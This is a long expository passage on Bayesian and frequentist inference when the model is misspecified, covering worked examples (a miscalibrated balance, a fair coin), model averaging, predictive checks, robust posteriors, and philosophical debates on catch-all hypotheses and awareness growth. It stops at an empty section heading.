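Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of the distributions it allows produced the data. If the strips are bad, every test is positive, but the inspector's first list allows only rates of 1 and 20 per cent, so the list is misspecified.

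To predict where the posterior will go in such a case, statisticians measure how far each listed distribution is from the truth by its Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P₀ is the true distribution and P a listed one, with probabilities (or densities) p₀ and p, then

KL(P₀ ‖ P) = the average of log[p₀(x) / p(x)] over data x drawn from P₀

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With independent observations, each one adds log[a(x) / b(x)] to the log odds of A over B, where A and B are two listed distributions. On average, this adds KL(P₀ ‖ B) − KL(P₀ ‖ A), so if A is even slightly closer to the truth than B, the odds in its favour grow exponentially with the amount of data, however far both are from the truth. For the inspector with bad strips, the divergence is log 5 ≈ 1.6 for "careless" and log 100 ≈ 4.6 for "careful". The difference is log 20,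 so each strip multiplies the odds in favour of "careless" by 20.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that even when the truth may be missing from the model, under certain conditions the posterior becomes confined to a particular set of parameter values as the sample grows. This set can contain more than one value, and the posterior may keep shifting within it.

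This can happen with a coin. Suppose the coin is fair but the model allows only a 40 per cent or a 60 per cent chance of heads, which are equally far from the truth. The odds for 60 per cent over 40 per cent are 1.5 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails, and that difference changes at random. After 10,000 tosses it is typically around 80 in one direction or the other, which gives odds of more than a trillion to one for one false hypothesis over the other. With enough further tosses, the odds will come to favour the other just as strongly.

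The posterior behaves in a more orderly way when a single distribution in the model is closest to the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out its shape for smooth models with a finite number of parameters. They extended a classical theorem, which states that if the model is correct and there is plenty of data, the posterior approaches a normal curve around the true parameter value. If the model is wrong, the posterior still approaches a normal curve, but around the parameter value whose distribution has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. Its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of observations, as it would if the model were right.

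More data therefore make the analyst more certain about the best of the distributions in the model, even if that distribution is a poor one. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that the effect of a badly chosen prior fades as the sample grows, whereas the effect of misspecification generally does not.

A more flexible model is more likely to include the truth, but the same rule applies. An earlier paper by Kleijn and van der Vaart, *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006), covers models with infinitely many parameters, such as those that estimate a whole unknown curve. Even if the truth lies at some distance from such a model, the posterior puts all its probability on the model whenever the prior does.

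### An offset of a tenth of a gram

A constant shift like the one in the LEP example does not shrink as the data accumulate. A simpler measurement shows how often the published interval then misses the truth. Suppose a laboratory weighs one object *n* times, and the readings scatter at random with a known standard deviation of 1 gram. The balance also reads 0.1 grams too high every time, but nobody knows this. The laboratory models each reading as the true weight plus random scatter.

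With no strong prior opinion about the weight, the Bayesian 95 per cent interval is the average reading plus or minus 1.96/√*n*. The average scatters around a point 0.1 grams above the true weight with a standard error of 1/√*n*, so the offset amounts to 0.1√*n* standard errors. Writing Φ(*z*) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, the share of such intervals that contain the true weight is

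Φ(1.96 − 0.1√*n*) − Φ(−1.96 − 0.1√*n*)

| Readings | Half-width of the interval | Offset in standard errors | Intervals that contain the true weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.392 g | 0.5 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.196 g | 1 | 83% |
| 400 | 0.098 g | 2 | 48% |
| 1,600 | 0.049 g | 4 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.020 g | 10 | fewer than one in a trillion |

With 25 readings the interval is wide enough, relative to the offset, to contain the true value almost as often as claimed, but with 10,000 readings it is so narrow that it practically never does. By following the usual advice to collect more data, the laboratory has turned a slightly overconfident statement into one that is almost certainly false.

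Strictly speaking, this model is correctly specified. The readings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 gram, as the model allows, so the best distribution in the model has zero Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. The laboratory's mistake is to interpret the centre of the distribution as the object's weight, when it is the weight plus 0.1 grams. A model can therefore omit a cause that matters and still describe the data perfectly.

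The same thing happens to frequentist confidence intervals, which use no prior. A 95 per cent confidence interval is calculated by a method whose intervals should contain the true value in 95 per cent of repetitions. For the balance, the standard confidence interval is again the average plus or minus 1.96/√*n*, so every figure in the table applies to it unchanged.

This agreement holds beyond the example. The maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the data most probable and the usual centre of a confidence interval, approaches the same closest distribution as the Bayesian posterior. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) extends the point to any other procedure that relies on the model. A confidence interval's stated coverage of 95 per cent is itself calculated from the model. In *Position*, Melev and Kauermann (2025)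 criticise Bayesian uncertainty statements and take the frequentist side, but they too acknowledge that frequentist methods are valid only if the analyst has specified the correct class of models.

Frequentists have one advantage when the model is wrong about the scatter. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a model that fixes the standard deviation at 1 when it is really σ. The posterior then has the right centre but the wrong width. If σ is 2, a 95 per cent interval is half as wide as it should be and contains the true mean only about 67 per cent of the time. A "sandwich" formula avoids this by estimating the width from the variation in the data instead of taking it from the model. On the balance, however, the scatter is exactly what the model assumes, so the sandwich formula gives the same misplaced interval.

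### Averaging over several models

An analyst who doubts a model can use several. Bayesian model averaging gives each model a prior probability, updates it with the data, and weights the models' predictions by the resulting posterior probabilities. This is a sensible way to handle doubt about which of the listed models is right, but the weights sum to one over the list, so a model left off the list gets no weight.

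The laboratory might average three models of the balance: one with normal scatter, one that allows more extreme readings, and one in which the scatter changes with temperature. All three treat the centre of the readings as the true weight. Each gives an interval centred 0.1 grams too high, and so does any average of the three.

The usual classification of such situations comes from a 1994 textbook by José Bernardo and Adrian Smith, and *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) summarises it. In the M-closed setting (M stands for the list of models), the true model is on the list, although nobody knows which it is. In the M-complete setting, the true model exists but is not on the list, and analysts use the list anyway because it is easier to compute with or explain. In the M-open setting, analysts know that the true model is missing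 but cannot write it down, perhaps for lack of time or expertise.

Model averaging suits only the M-closed setting, in which the true model is among those listed. In the other two settings, given enough data, it puts all its weight on the listed model closest to the truth. According to *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024), standard software still assumes the M-closed setting by default, because it spreads the prior over the listed models as if one of them were true.

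The definitions vary in a way that matters for ontological uncertainty. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) classifies a problem as M-closed when people *believe* that one of the models covers the truth, and as M-open when nobody can conceptualise the process behind the data. By this definition, the inspector was in the M-closed setting until she thought of the strips, because she believed that one of her two hypotheses was right. The definition in Yao and colleagues' summary does not clearly cover her case, because her list did not contain the truth and she did not know this.

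Model averaging can also waste useful information, because it ends up putting all the weight on a single model. Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, notes that this tends to happen even when a mixture would predict better, and *Bayesian Ensembling* (2025) adds that the resulting predictions can be arbitrarily worse than those from other weights. Yao and colleagues recommend stacking instead, which leaves out each data point in turn, fits the models to the rest, and chooses the weights that give the best combined predictions of the omitted points.

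In the coin example, stacking gives each of the two false models half the weight and so predicts a 50 per cent chance of heads, which is correct. Model averaging would predict about 40 or about 60 per cent, depending on how the tosses happen to fall. But stacking weights cannot be negative and must sum to one, so the stacked prediction always lies between 40 and 60 per cent. If the true chance of heads is 70 per cent, the best stacking can do is put all the weight on the 60 per cent model.

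The theory behind stacking has the same kind of limit. *Frequentist Oracle Properties* explains that proofs about stacking's behaviour in large samples have to assume the M-complete setting, because proving that a method approaches the truth requires assuming that there is a truth.

### Checking the model against the data

Many statisticians would reply that this describes bad practice. George Box, who wrote in 1976 that all models are wrong, saw statistical work as alternating between estimation and criticism. In estimation, the analyst assumes the model and works out its parameters, while in criticism, the analyst drops that assumption and asks whether data like these would be plausible if the model were true.

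Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi defended a similar view in a 2013 paper on the philosophy of Bayesian statistics. They objected to the picture of a Bayesian who updates probabilities over a fixed list of models until the true one has nearly all the probability. In the applied work they admire, researchers know their model is false. They use Bayes' theorem to fit it, look for ways it fails, and then improve or replace it. They make little use of the posterior probability of the model as a whole, so it does little harm that this probability is relative to a closed list.

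Their main tool is the posterior predictive check, which has four steps.

1. Draw a value of the parameters from the posterior.
2. Use the model with those parameters to simulate a new data set of the same size as the real one.
3. Calculate some summary of the simulated data, such as the largest value.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and see where the same summary of the real data falls among the simulated ones.

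If hardly any simulated data set is as extreme as the real one, the model has failed to reproduce that feature of the data.

The inspector can naturally summarize her data by the number of positive strips. With two hypotheses on her list, almost every draw from the posterior is "careless", and the simulation then produces five positives out of five about three times in 10,000. The real data are far out in the tail, which clearly warns her that the list is inadequate, even though she hasn't thought of contaminated strips. A predictive check can show that every hypothesis on the list fails because it compares them with the data, whereas Bayes' theorem compares them with one another.

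Such a check does not identify what is missing. The strips might be bad, or one infected sauce might have gone into all five dishes, in which case closing the kitchen would be right. The inspector has to think of these explanations herself.

Whether a check finds an omission also depends on which summary of the data it uses. Suppose a draught makes the balance read 0.1 grams too high only in the afternoon, when the laboratory takes half of its 10,000 readings. The afternoon average exceeds the morning average by 0.1 grams, with a standard error of 0.02, so a check on that difference would easily find the problem. A check on the overall spread of the readings would probably miss it, because the draught raises their variance only from 1 to 1.0025, much less than the variance changes by chance. The analyst has to suspect that the time of day matters, or at least to have recorded it and looked.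 With only 100 readings, even a check on the time of day would probably miss the problem, because the standard error of the difference would be 0.2 grams, twice the size of the effect.

The constant offset escapes every check of this kind. Let μ be the true weight, *b* the offset and εᵢ the random scatter in reading *i*, so that each reading is

yᵢ = μ + *b* + εᵢ

The average reading is μ + *b* plus the average scatter. Analysts look for trouble in the residuals, the differences between the readings and the model's fitted value. Here the residual of reading *i* is εᵢ minus the average scatter. The offset *b* cancels out, so the residuals are identical to those from a perfect balance. A histogram, a plot against time and a posterior predictive check using any summary would all look satisfactory, however many readings were taken.

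The readings depend on the weight μ and the offset *b* only through their sum. A 100-gram object on a balance that reads 0.1 grams too high produces any given set of readings with the same probability as a 100.1-gram object on a perfect balance. Even if the laboratory adds *b* to the model, the readings provide no information about how to split the sum. The interval for the weight would widen, but by an amount that depends on the laboratory's prior guess about the size of the offset. The same is true of the "discrepancy terms" that some modellers add for a model's unknown error.

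Only information from outside the readings can separate the weight from the offset. The laboratory could weigh a reference mass, or it might already know something about the object. In a 1980 paper, Box proposed comparing the data with what the model and the prior together predict. If a certificate gives the object's weight to within about 0.02 grams, an average of 10,000 readings that is 0.1 grams too high would stand out.

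Checking the model therefore works well for the inspector's problem but does not solve the laboratory's. It exposes only omissions that make the data look odd under the model, and some of the most damaging omissions do not have that effect.

### Posteriors that stay wide

Statisticians have also tried to change the calculation so that the posterior does not become overconfident in the first place. Much of this work starts from another way of writing Bayes' theorem. The posterior is the probability distribution Q over the parameters θ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

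Σᵢ ∫ −log p_θ(xᵢ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q ‖ prior)

The integral measures how badly the parameter values fit each observation xᵢ, averaged over Q. The second part penalizes moving away from the prior. As Jewson explains, this version doesn't require the model to be true. It describes the posterior as a compromise between fitting the data and staying near the prior, so statisticians can adjust it.

The simplest adjustment multiplies the data part by a number *w*, the learning rate. With *w* below one, the data count for less and the posterior is wider. If the laboratory sets *w* to 0.25, its interval doubles in width, and with 400 readings it contains the true weight about 97 per cent of the time instead of 48. But a fixed learning rate only postpones the failure, because the interval still narrows as readings accumulate. With 10,000 readings, its half-width is 0.039 grams and it misses the true weight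 almost every time.

The coarsened posterior, which Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson proposed in 2018, goes further by conditioning on the data being close to those observed, rather than exactly equal to them. In a common approximation, it treats *n* readings as only α*n*/(α + *n*) readings, where the analyst chooses α. If α is 100, then 10,000 readings count as 99, and the interval's half-width never falls below 0.196 grams. This interval contains the true weight no matter how many readings the laboratory takes, but it would not if the offset were 0.3 grams. Choosing α amounts to guessing how wrong the model is, and the analyst cannot work that out from the balance readings.

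Much recent work aims at correct coverage of the closest parameter value in the model. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models with Mixed-Domain Data* (2026) includes a simple example in which the standard 95 per cent interval covers this value only about 56 per cent of the time in large samples. In 500 simulated data sets of 50 observations each, the standard interval covered it 55 per cent of the time and the corrected one 92 per cent. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) achieves correct coverage in large samples for models of counts and other discrete data, without a learning rate to tune. These methods solve the problem of misjudged scatter, but on the balance they would give the correct interval for the weight plus 0.1 grams, not for the weight itself.

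Other methods change which parameter value the posterior approaches. They replace −log p_θ(x) with a different measure of misfit, called a loss, to produce a Gibbs posterior. Suppose that 2 per cent of the balance's readings are 10 grams too high because of typing errors. The ordinary posterior would approach the average, which is 0.2 grams too high. A Gibbs posterior that uses the absolute size of the error as its loss would approach the median, which is only about 0.03 grams too high. Jewson warns that the new loss has no natural scale, so the posterior's width needs calibrating separately. Such a posterior protects well against an omitted cause that affects a few readings, but not against one that affects them all equally, since the median then shifts by the full offset.

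A change of emphasis from parameters to predictions has produced the most distinctive proposal. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, object that a posterior which narrows to a point conflicts with what scientists mean by uncertainty. They mention the Hubble tension in cosmology, where measurements of the expansion of the universe contradict the standard model's prediction. More of the same unexplained data would not make a cosmologist more confident in the model. They therefore choose the distribution Q that minimises

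Σᵢ −log ∫ p_θ(xᵢ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q ‖ prior)

The logarithm is now outside the integral, so the new posterior averages the predictions and then scores the result, whereas the ordinary posterior scores each parameter value separately and averages the scores. For the fair coin with two listed possibilities, the ordinary score is about 0.714 per toss however the probability is divided between them, so keeping both gains nothing. The new score improves to 0.693 when each has half, so the new posterior stays evenly divided as the data accumulate.

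McLatchie and colleagues show that, with enough data, their posterior predicts better than ordinary and Gibbs posteriors whenever some mixture of the listed distributions predicts better than any one of them. In one of their experiments, the effect of a variable switches at random between +2 and −2, while the model assumes one fixed effect. A mixture of two versions of the model describes these data exactly, and their posterior recovers it. If the model is correct, their posterior narrows to a point as usual. Its predictions have the right coverage in large samples if a mixture can reproduce the truth. Otherwise some error generally remains, and McLatchie and colleagues find that coverage is approximately correct when that error is small.

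The method was hard to use at first because the posterior has no explicit formula. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, found an approximation that has one, built from *m* parameter values sampled jointly. Standard simulation software can handle it, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*. They tried it on problems from epidemiology, spatial statistics and nuclear physics. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) applies the prediction-oriented approach to errors in a model's form.

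Better predictions do not always mean better knowledge of the quantity of interest. Melev and Kauermann propose using held-out data to adjust a Bayesian model's prediction intervals so that, with high probability, they have their stated coverage. But even a perfect adjustment would only help the laboratory predict the next reading on the same faulty balance. Predictive Bayes, another family of methods, replaces the prior and likelihood with a rule for predicting unseen observations. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (2026) finds that the resulting intervals need not have their stated coverage when that rule is wrong.

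How well a predictively oriented posterior handles an omitted cause depends on whether the cause varies. Suppose a fault makes the balance read 3 grams too high on a random half of the readings. The ordinary posterior narrows around a point 1.5 grams above the true weight, which matches neither the true weight nor the faulty readings. The predictively oriented posterior ends with two clusters, one at the true weight and one 3 grams above it. The two clusters show that the model is missing something, but not which cluster is right. If the fault instead adds 3 grams to every reading, a single listed distribution fits the data perfectly, and the posterior narrows to one cluster, 3 grams too high.

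## Can "something else" be given a probability?

Someone who suspects that a list of hypotheses is incomplete can add the hypothesis that none of the others is true. Philosophers call this the catch-all hypothesis. Like the "other" scenario in an accident analysis, it makes the list logically complete. But Bayes' theorem needs a prior and a likelihood for every hypothesis, and it is hard to see how to get either one for "something else".

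### The exchange of 1962

Several leading statisticians argued about this question in a discussion published in 1962. The philosopher Deborah Mayo typed out much of it for her blog, in a post called *G.A. Barnard*.

George Barnard preferred to report likelihoods instead of probabilities. He argued that probabilities add up to one only over a complete list of the hypotheses that might explain the data, and he thought nobody could write such a list. Leonard Savage agreed that lists are often less complete than people like to think, but said that anyone can complete one by adding "something else". He admitted that the probability of the data given "something else" is likely to be very vague. He thought the prior probability of "something else" was perhaps poorly defined but usually "definitely very small".

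Barnard then asked how probable it is that a penny comes up heads, given "something else". An invented example shows why the answer matters. Suppose a statistician thinks that a penny is either fair or lands heads 60 per cent of the time. She divides 99 per cent of the probability equally between these hypotheses, leaves 1 per cent for "something else", and then sees ten heads in ten tosses. The probability of ten heads is about 0.001 for the fair penny and 0.006 for the biased one. For "something else" it could be 1, if the penny has two heads, or 0, if it has two tails. Depending on the value she uses, the posterior probability of "something else" ranges from 0 to 74 per cent, and that of the biased penny from 86 down to 22 per cent. Even a small prior on "something else" can therefore make the posterior probabilities very uncertain when the data fit every listed hypothesis badly.

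Savage's own example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Asking for it assumes that there is one, but californium might turn straight into vapour or soften gradually like glass. He observed that Bayes' theorem still gives a probability distribution for the melting point, conditional on its existence, without needing any numbers for the alternatives.

Dennis Lindley took the same view and called Barnard's objection a red herring. He said a posterior distribution describes the probabilities among the hypotheses people have suggested, and if somebody proposes a brilliant new one tomorrow, statisticians add it. Maurice Bartlett objected that the new hypothesis's prior would then go from zero one day to more than zero the next. Lindley replied that the prior had never been zero and was some number ε. Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1 and that the letter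 had "an emotional significance", since mathematicians normally use it for something tiny. Lindley said he did not care what ε was as long as it was not 1.

Lindley was right that two hypotheses can be compared whatever numbers the statistician uses for "something else". After ten heads, the 60 per cent penny is about six times as probable as the fair one. But as Barnard said, the likelihoods already provide that comparison. Probability adds only the odds on a hypothesis against everything else, and those odds depend on the two numbers for "something else", which nobody has.

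Barnard also imagined two pennies, each with a probability of one third of being unbiased, where the statistician had considered different alternatives for each. He saw no reason to treat the two results alike. Lindley answered that a probability of one third means the same thing in both cases, and that he would bet at 2 to 1 on either. Barnard said this would make sense only if he knew that the conditions were true. I. J. Good suggested a conditional bet, which is called off if the condition fails. That works for a bet, but few practical decisions can be undone this way. A food inspector who closes a restaurant can't reverse the effects of the closure if the true explanation turns out to have been missing from her list.

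Lindley fell back on the point that all probabilities are conditional, and Barnard agreed. The disagreement was about how people treat the answer. Egon Pearson suggested that statisticians start out knowing perfectly well that their probabilities are conditional, but "when you come to the answer you forget about it".

### A reserve that shrinks

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony included the catch-all in a general account of scientific inference. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) explain in *New theory about old evidence* that he proposed giving numerical priors to the hypotheses scientists seriously consider, but none to the catch-all. In his view, the rules of probability apply within the area each investigation marks out. His proposal openly accepts Lindley's reading, because every probability is relative to the investigation.

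In 1992 another philosopher, John Earman, considered what happens if the catch-all does have a probability. Each new theory then takes its prior from the catch-all, a step he called shaving off. The older theories keep their probabilities, but the catch-all shrinks each time. If it starts with 10 per cent and every new theory takes half of what is left, the first gets 5 per cent and the tenth gets about one part in 10,000. Earman feared that later theories would eventually start with too little probability to stand much of a chance.

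The handicap is real but not always large. In this example, the data would have to favour the tenth theory over the first by a factor of 512 to make the two equally probable, and the food inspector's five positive strips favoured contamination over a careless kitchen by more than that. Earman also doubted that shaving off describes scientific revolutions, in which the range of possibilities changes, and this objection is harder to answer.

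### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn turned Shimony's idea into a formal theory, which they call open-minded Bayesianism. It has two basic versions, vocal and silent.

In the vocal version the catch-all has a prior and a likelihood, but only as symbols. Let τ be its prior and *x* the probability of the data E if it is true. For a hypothesis Hᵢ on the list, Bayes' theorem becomes

P(Hᵢ | E) = (1 − τ) P(Hᵢ | list) P(E | Hᵢ) / [(1 − τ) P(E | list) + τ*x*]

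Here "list" means that one of the listed hypotheses is true. Nobody can calculate this expression, because τ and *x* are unknown. But the ratio of two listed hypotheses' probabilities depends on neither, because the denominator and the factor 1 − τ cancel. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, part of τ becomes its prior, and the rest stays with the smaller catch-all. The new prior applies as if the hypothesis had been on the list from the start, so existing data can count for or against it.

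The silent version leaves out the symbols and makes every probability conditional on the list of hypotheses. The rule for adding a new hypothesis is to give it some probability *p* and multiply the probability of each old one by 1 − *p*. If two hypotheses have probabilities of 75 and 25 per cent and a new one is given 20 per cent, the old ones fall to 60 and 20 per cent, so the first is still three times as probable as the second.

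This version is simpler, but it places no restriction on *p*, so the old data may not affect how well the new hypothesis does. Wenmackers and Romeijn want the old data to count because of a puzzle that the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Scientists often treat facts they already know as support for a new theory, as the inspector does when she takes five positive strips as evidence for an explanation she thought of only afterwards. Yet updating again on a known fact changes no probabilities. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore recommend that scientists use the silent version most of the time and switch to the vocal version when a new hypothesis arrives, to give it a prior and calculate how well it fits the old data.

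They accept that the resulting probabilities are conditional on the truth being on the current list. They also think they escape Earman's worry that the reserve could run low, because their theory gives it no definite size. They do escape it, but without that size, anyone who has to act on the best hypothesis still lacks the odds Barnard was asking for.

### A guarantee lost and partly recovered

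Ordinary Bayesian inference uses a closed list of hypotheses. If the true hypothesis is on the list with a prior above zero, then with probability one the predictions approach the true probabilities as data accumulate. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, asked whether this still holds when the list can grow. They assumed that someone eventually formulates the true hypothesis, and examined whether the predictions converge after that.

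The guarantee still holds if only a limited number of new hypotheses arrive, because the list eventually stops changing, but it can fail if they keep arriving. In one example for the silent version, the true hypothesis is that a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time. New hypotheses keep arriving, each implying that the next toss will be tails. If the agent gives each one a probability of 20 per cent on arrival, its predicted chance of tails is at least 20 per cent whenever one arrives, double the true 10 per cent. If this goes on for ever, the predictions never settle on the truth.

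The hybrid version limits how much prior a new hypothesis can take, but Sterkenburg and de Heide proved that this does not solve the problem, because people can tailor a hypothesis to data they have already seen. Suppose a coin is fair, and the agent gives the fair-coin hypothesis a prior of 90 per cent and keeps 10 per cent in reserve. After 20 tosses, someone proposes a hypothesis on which the observed sequence was certain and the next toss has a 90 per cent chance of heads. This new hypothesis gets a prior of 5 per cent. Under the fair-coin hypothesis, the sequence had a probability of about one in a million, so the new hypothesis is now favoured by more than 50,000 to one, and the agent predicts heads with a probability of almost 90 per cent.

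Another twenty or so tosses would typically expose the new hypothesis, but by then someone may have tailored another one to the longer sequence. Its prior is smaller, since the reserve has shrunk, but one extra toss makes up for each halving of the prior, because every toss halves the probability that the fair-coin hypothesis gives to the whole sequence. Earman worried that late theories would have too little probability, but Sterkenburg and de Heide conclude that the danger is that they keep getting too much.

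Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair keeps the limited reserve but changes how the old data count. When a hypothesis joins the list, the agent treats it as if it had predicted all the past data just as well as the agent did. The hypothesis then gains no advantage from fitting those data, and it enters with a probability equal to its prior. They proved that under this rule, once somebody has formulated the true hypothesis, the agent's predictions of the next outcome converge to the true probabilities with probability one. They left open whether the same holds for predictions about the whole future.

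The repair gives up what Wenmackers and Romeijn were trying to explain. Suppose the inspector gives contaminated strips a probability of 1 in 1,000 when she thinks of them. Under the new rule, the five positives she has already seen do not raise it, and she would need five more before contamination became more probable than a careless kitchen. That seems too strict for her case. The contamination hypothesis would have predicted a run of positives before she ordered any dishes, whereas nobody could have stated the tailored coin hypothesis in advance. The rule does not distinguish between the two. It makes most sense where new hypotheses are plentiful and easy to fit to the data.

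Neither the guarantee nor its repair helps if nobody ever thinks of the truth.

### Becoming aware of a possibility

Economists and philosophers of decision-making study the same problem under the name "awareness growth", which means coming to consider a possibility one had not considered before. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count a person as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in a decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. One of their examples is based on 1920s Australia, where conservationists released a moth to destroy the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. A decision-maker who asks only whether the moth will eat the cactus has left out the possibility that the moth becomes a pest. The release succeeded, but some other species introduced to Australia turned out badly.

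Being unaware of an event differs from giving it a probability of zero. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, points out that a person who gives an event zero probability is certain that it won't happen and would stake everything on that. A person who is unaware of the event has no view on whether it will happen. The food inspector, for instance, was never certain that her strips were clean, although her first calculation treated her as if she were.

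In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for what should happen to a person's probabilities when awareness grows. They called it reverse Bayesianism. Let P be the probabilities before and P⁺ those afterwards. For any two incompatible possibilities A and B that the person already had in mind, both with probabilities above zero,

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

The new possibility gets its probability from the old ones in proportion, which is also what happens in the silent version of open-minded Bayesianism.

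Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, illustrate the rule with a film. Someone going to the cinema knows that the film is in French or German, and thinks German twice as likely. He has considered that it might be a thriller or a comedy, and then realises it might be a drama. This is an expansion, because the new possibility lies outside the old ones. If he realises instead that the language might be easy or difficult, that is a refinement, which divides the old possibilities more finely. Under the rule, he still thinks German twice as likely as French in both cases, which seems sensible.

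But a new possibility can also give someone a reason to reconsider the old ones. In another of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and concludes that they are having an affair. A friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. An affair now seems less likely to him relative to an innocent friendship, so the ratio of their probabilities changes, and he does not seem irrational.

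Defenders of the rule could say that the man first becomes aware of the party, with all ratios fixed, and then, in a separate step, changes his mind about the affair. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second step would be an odd kind of learning, because nothing prompts it. They restrict the rule to cases where the new possibility has no bearing on the comparison between the old ones.

Two examples in Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021) also cause trouble for the restricted rule. In the first, a guest is staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. The guest hears someone singing in the shower and gives a probability of one half to the landlord and one half to Bob. Bob is the only tenant he has thought of, so he also gives a probability of one half to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to him that there may be another tenant. In the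 second example, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. She gives heads a probability of one half, and gives the same probability to tails and to the lion. She then becomes aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side.

| | Before | After, with illustrative figures |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 |
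| Other tenant | not considered | 0.2 |
| *Any tenant* | *0.5* | *0.6* |
| | | |
| Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lion | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Stonehenge | not considered | 0.1 |
| *Tails* | *0.5* | *0.5* |

Before the change, the probabilities and the logical relations are the same in both cases. Afterwards, the guest should keep the landlord and Bob equally probable and raise the total probability for tenants, while the person with the coin should keep heads and tails equally probable and lower the probability of the lion. The original rule would give the new possibility zero probability in both cases, because it does not allow "Bob" and "any tenant", or "lion" and "tails", to have different probabilities. The restricted rule works for the flat but gives the wrong answer for the coin, because it keeps heads and the lion equally probable and so makes tails more probable than heads.

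Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction will make the rule work, because the right answer depends on something missing from the earlier probabilities. She suggests that people have attitudes even to possibilities they have never consciously considered, which would explain why a second tenant would astonish an old friend of the household but not a first-time visitor. The reasons for the probabilities also seem to matter. The coin's probabilities of one half came from its symmetry, which has nothing to do with the engraving, while the guest's came from counting the people he thought might live there.

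Schipper keeps the ratio rule but allows a person to be unsure which prior is right. She considers several priors, has a degree of confidence in each, and acts on the one she is most confident in. When she becomes aware of something new, she extends every prior by the ratio rule, spreads her confidence over the extended priors, and again chooses the one she is most confident in.

The result can look like a violation of the rule. Say she has 99 per cent confidence in a prior that makes *p* and not-*p* equally likely, and 1 per cent in a prior that makes *p* twice as likely as not-*p*. The rule does not settle how the new possibility divides the old ones, so it permits many extensions of each prior. If she spreads the 99 per cent evenly over 100 extensions of the first prior, each gets 0.99 per cent. If she puts the 1 per cent on a single extension of the second, she has more confidence in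 that extension than in any other, so she adopts it and now thinks *p* twice as likely as not-*p*.

Schipper reads this as either a criticism of reverse Bayesianism or a generalisation of it, suited to experiences that upset a person's whole outlook. The proposal lets someone abandon a prior when its basis turns out to be defective. But in the example she switches priors because of how finely she divides her confidence, and the new possibility itself gives her no reason to switch. If she averaged over her priors instead of picking one, the probability of *p* would be about 50.2 per cent both before and after.

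### De Canson's defence of the ordinary theory

Most of these proposals start from the belief that ordinary Bayesianism cannot handle new possibilities, because it would need a catch-all with a definite probability. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) rejects that belief. Her example is a person who has received a wrapped book, thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems, and has never heard of short stories.

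Her first argument is that catch-alls are not especially hard to judge. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient can think the book may well be something other than a novel or poems without being able to say what. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may have good grounds for expecting today's to fail too. A person may also understand two listed hypotheses perfectly and still have no idea which is more likely.

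She also argues that ordinary Bayesianism needs catch-alls anyway, because its rules require anyone with a probability for "novel or poems" to have one for "neither". Awareness growth then consists of dividing a possibility that was already there. When the recipient learns about short stories, "neither" splits into "short stories" and "something else still". In an urn example of Schipper's, someone expects a red ball with probability 1/2, a blue one with 1/4 and a new colour with 1/4. On becoming aware of green, they might divide the last quarter into 1/16 for green and 3/16 for other new colours, and leave red and blue unchanged.

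This account is simpler than the alternatives, and it makes Mahtani's flat example less puzzling. Unless the guest was certain that nobody else could be singing, "landlord" and "Bob" each had a probability slightly below a half. De Canson is also right that a person can have good reasons to give "something else" a high or low probability.

Her examples do less to answer Barnard, who wanted the probability of particular data given "something else". The giver's taste is direct evidence about whether the book is unusual, but ten heads in a row are evidence about "some other kind of penny" only through the particular kinds of penny it might be. Ruhmkorff (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, contrasts the hypothesis that the Earth's rotation completely explains the Sun's apparent motion across the sky with the hypothesis that it does not. Some versions of the second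 hypothesis predict that nearby stars will appear to shift as the Earth moves, and others do not, so an astronomer who looks for such a shift cannot say how probable the shift is if the second hypothesis is true.

The same difficulty affects any hypothesis that groups many cases together, such as "the penny is biased" when nobody has said by how much. A statistician handles the penny hypothesis by assigning weights to the possible biases. With a catch-all, nobody can list the cases to weight. This is a difference of degree, but it is large enough to matter.

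### Alternatives nobody has thought of

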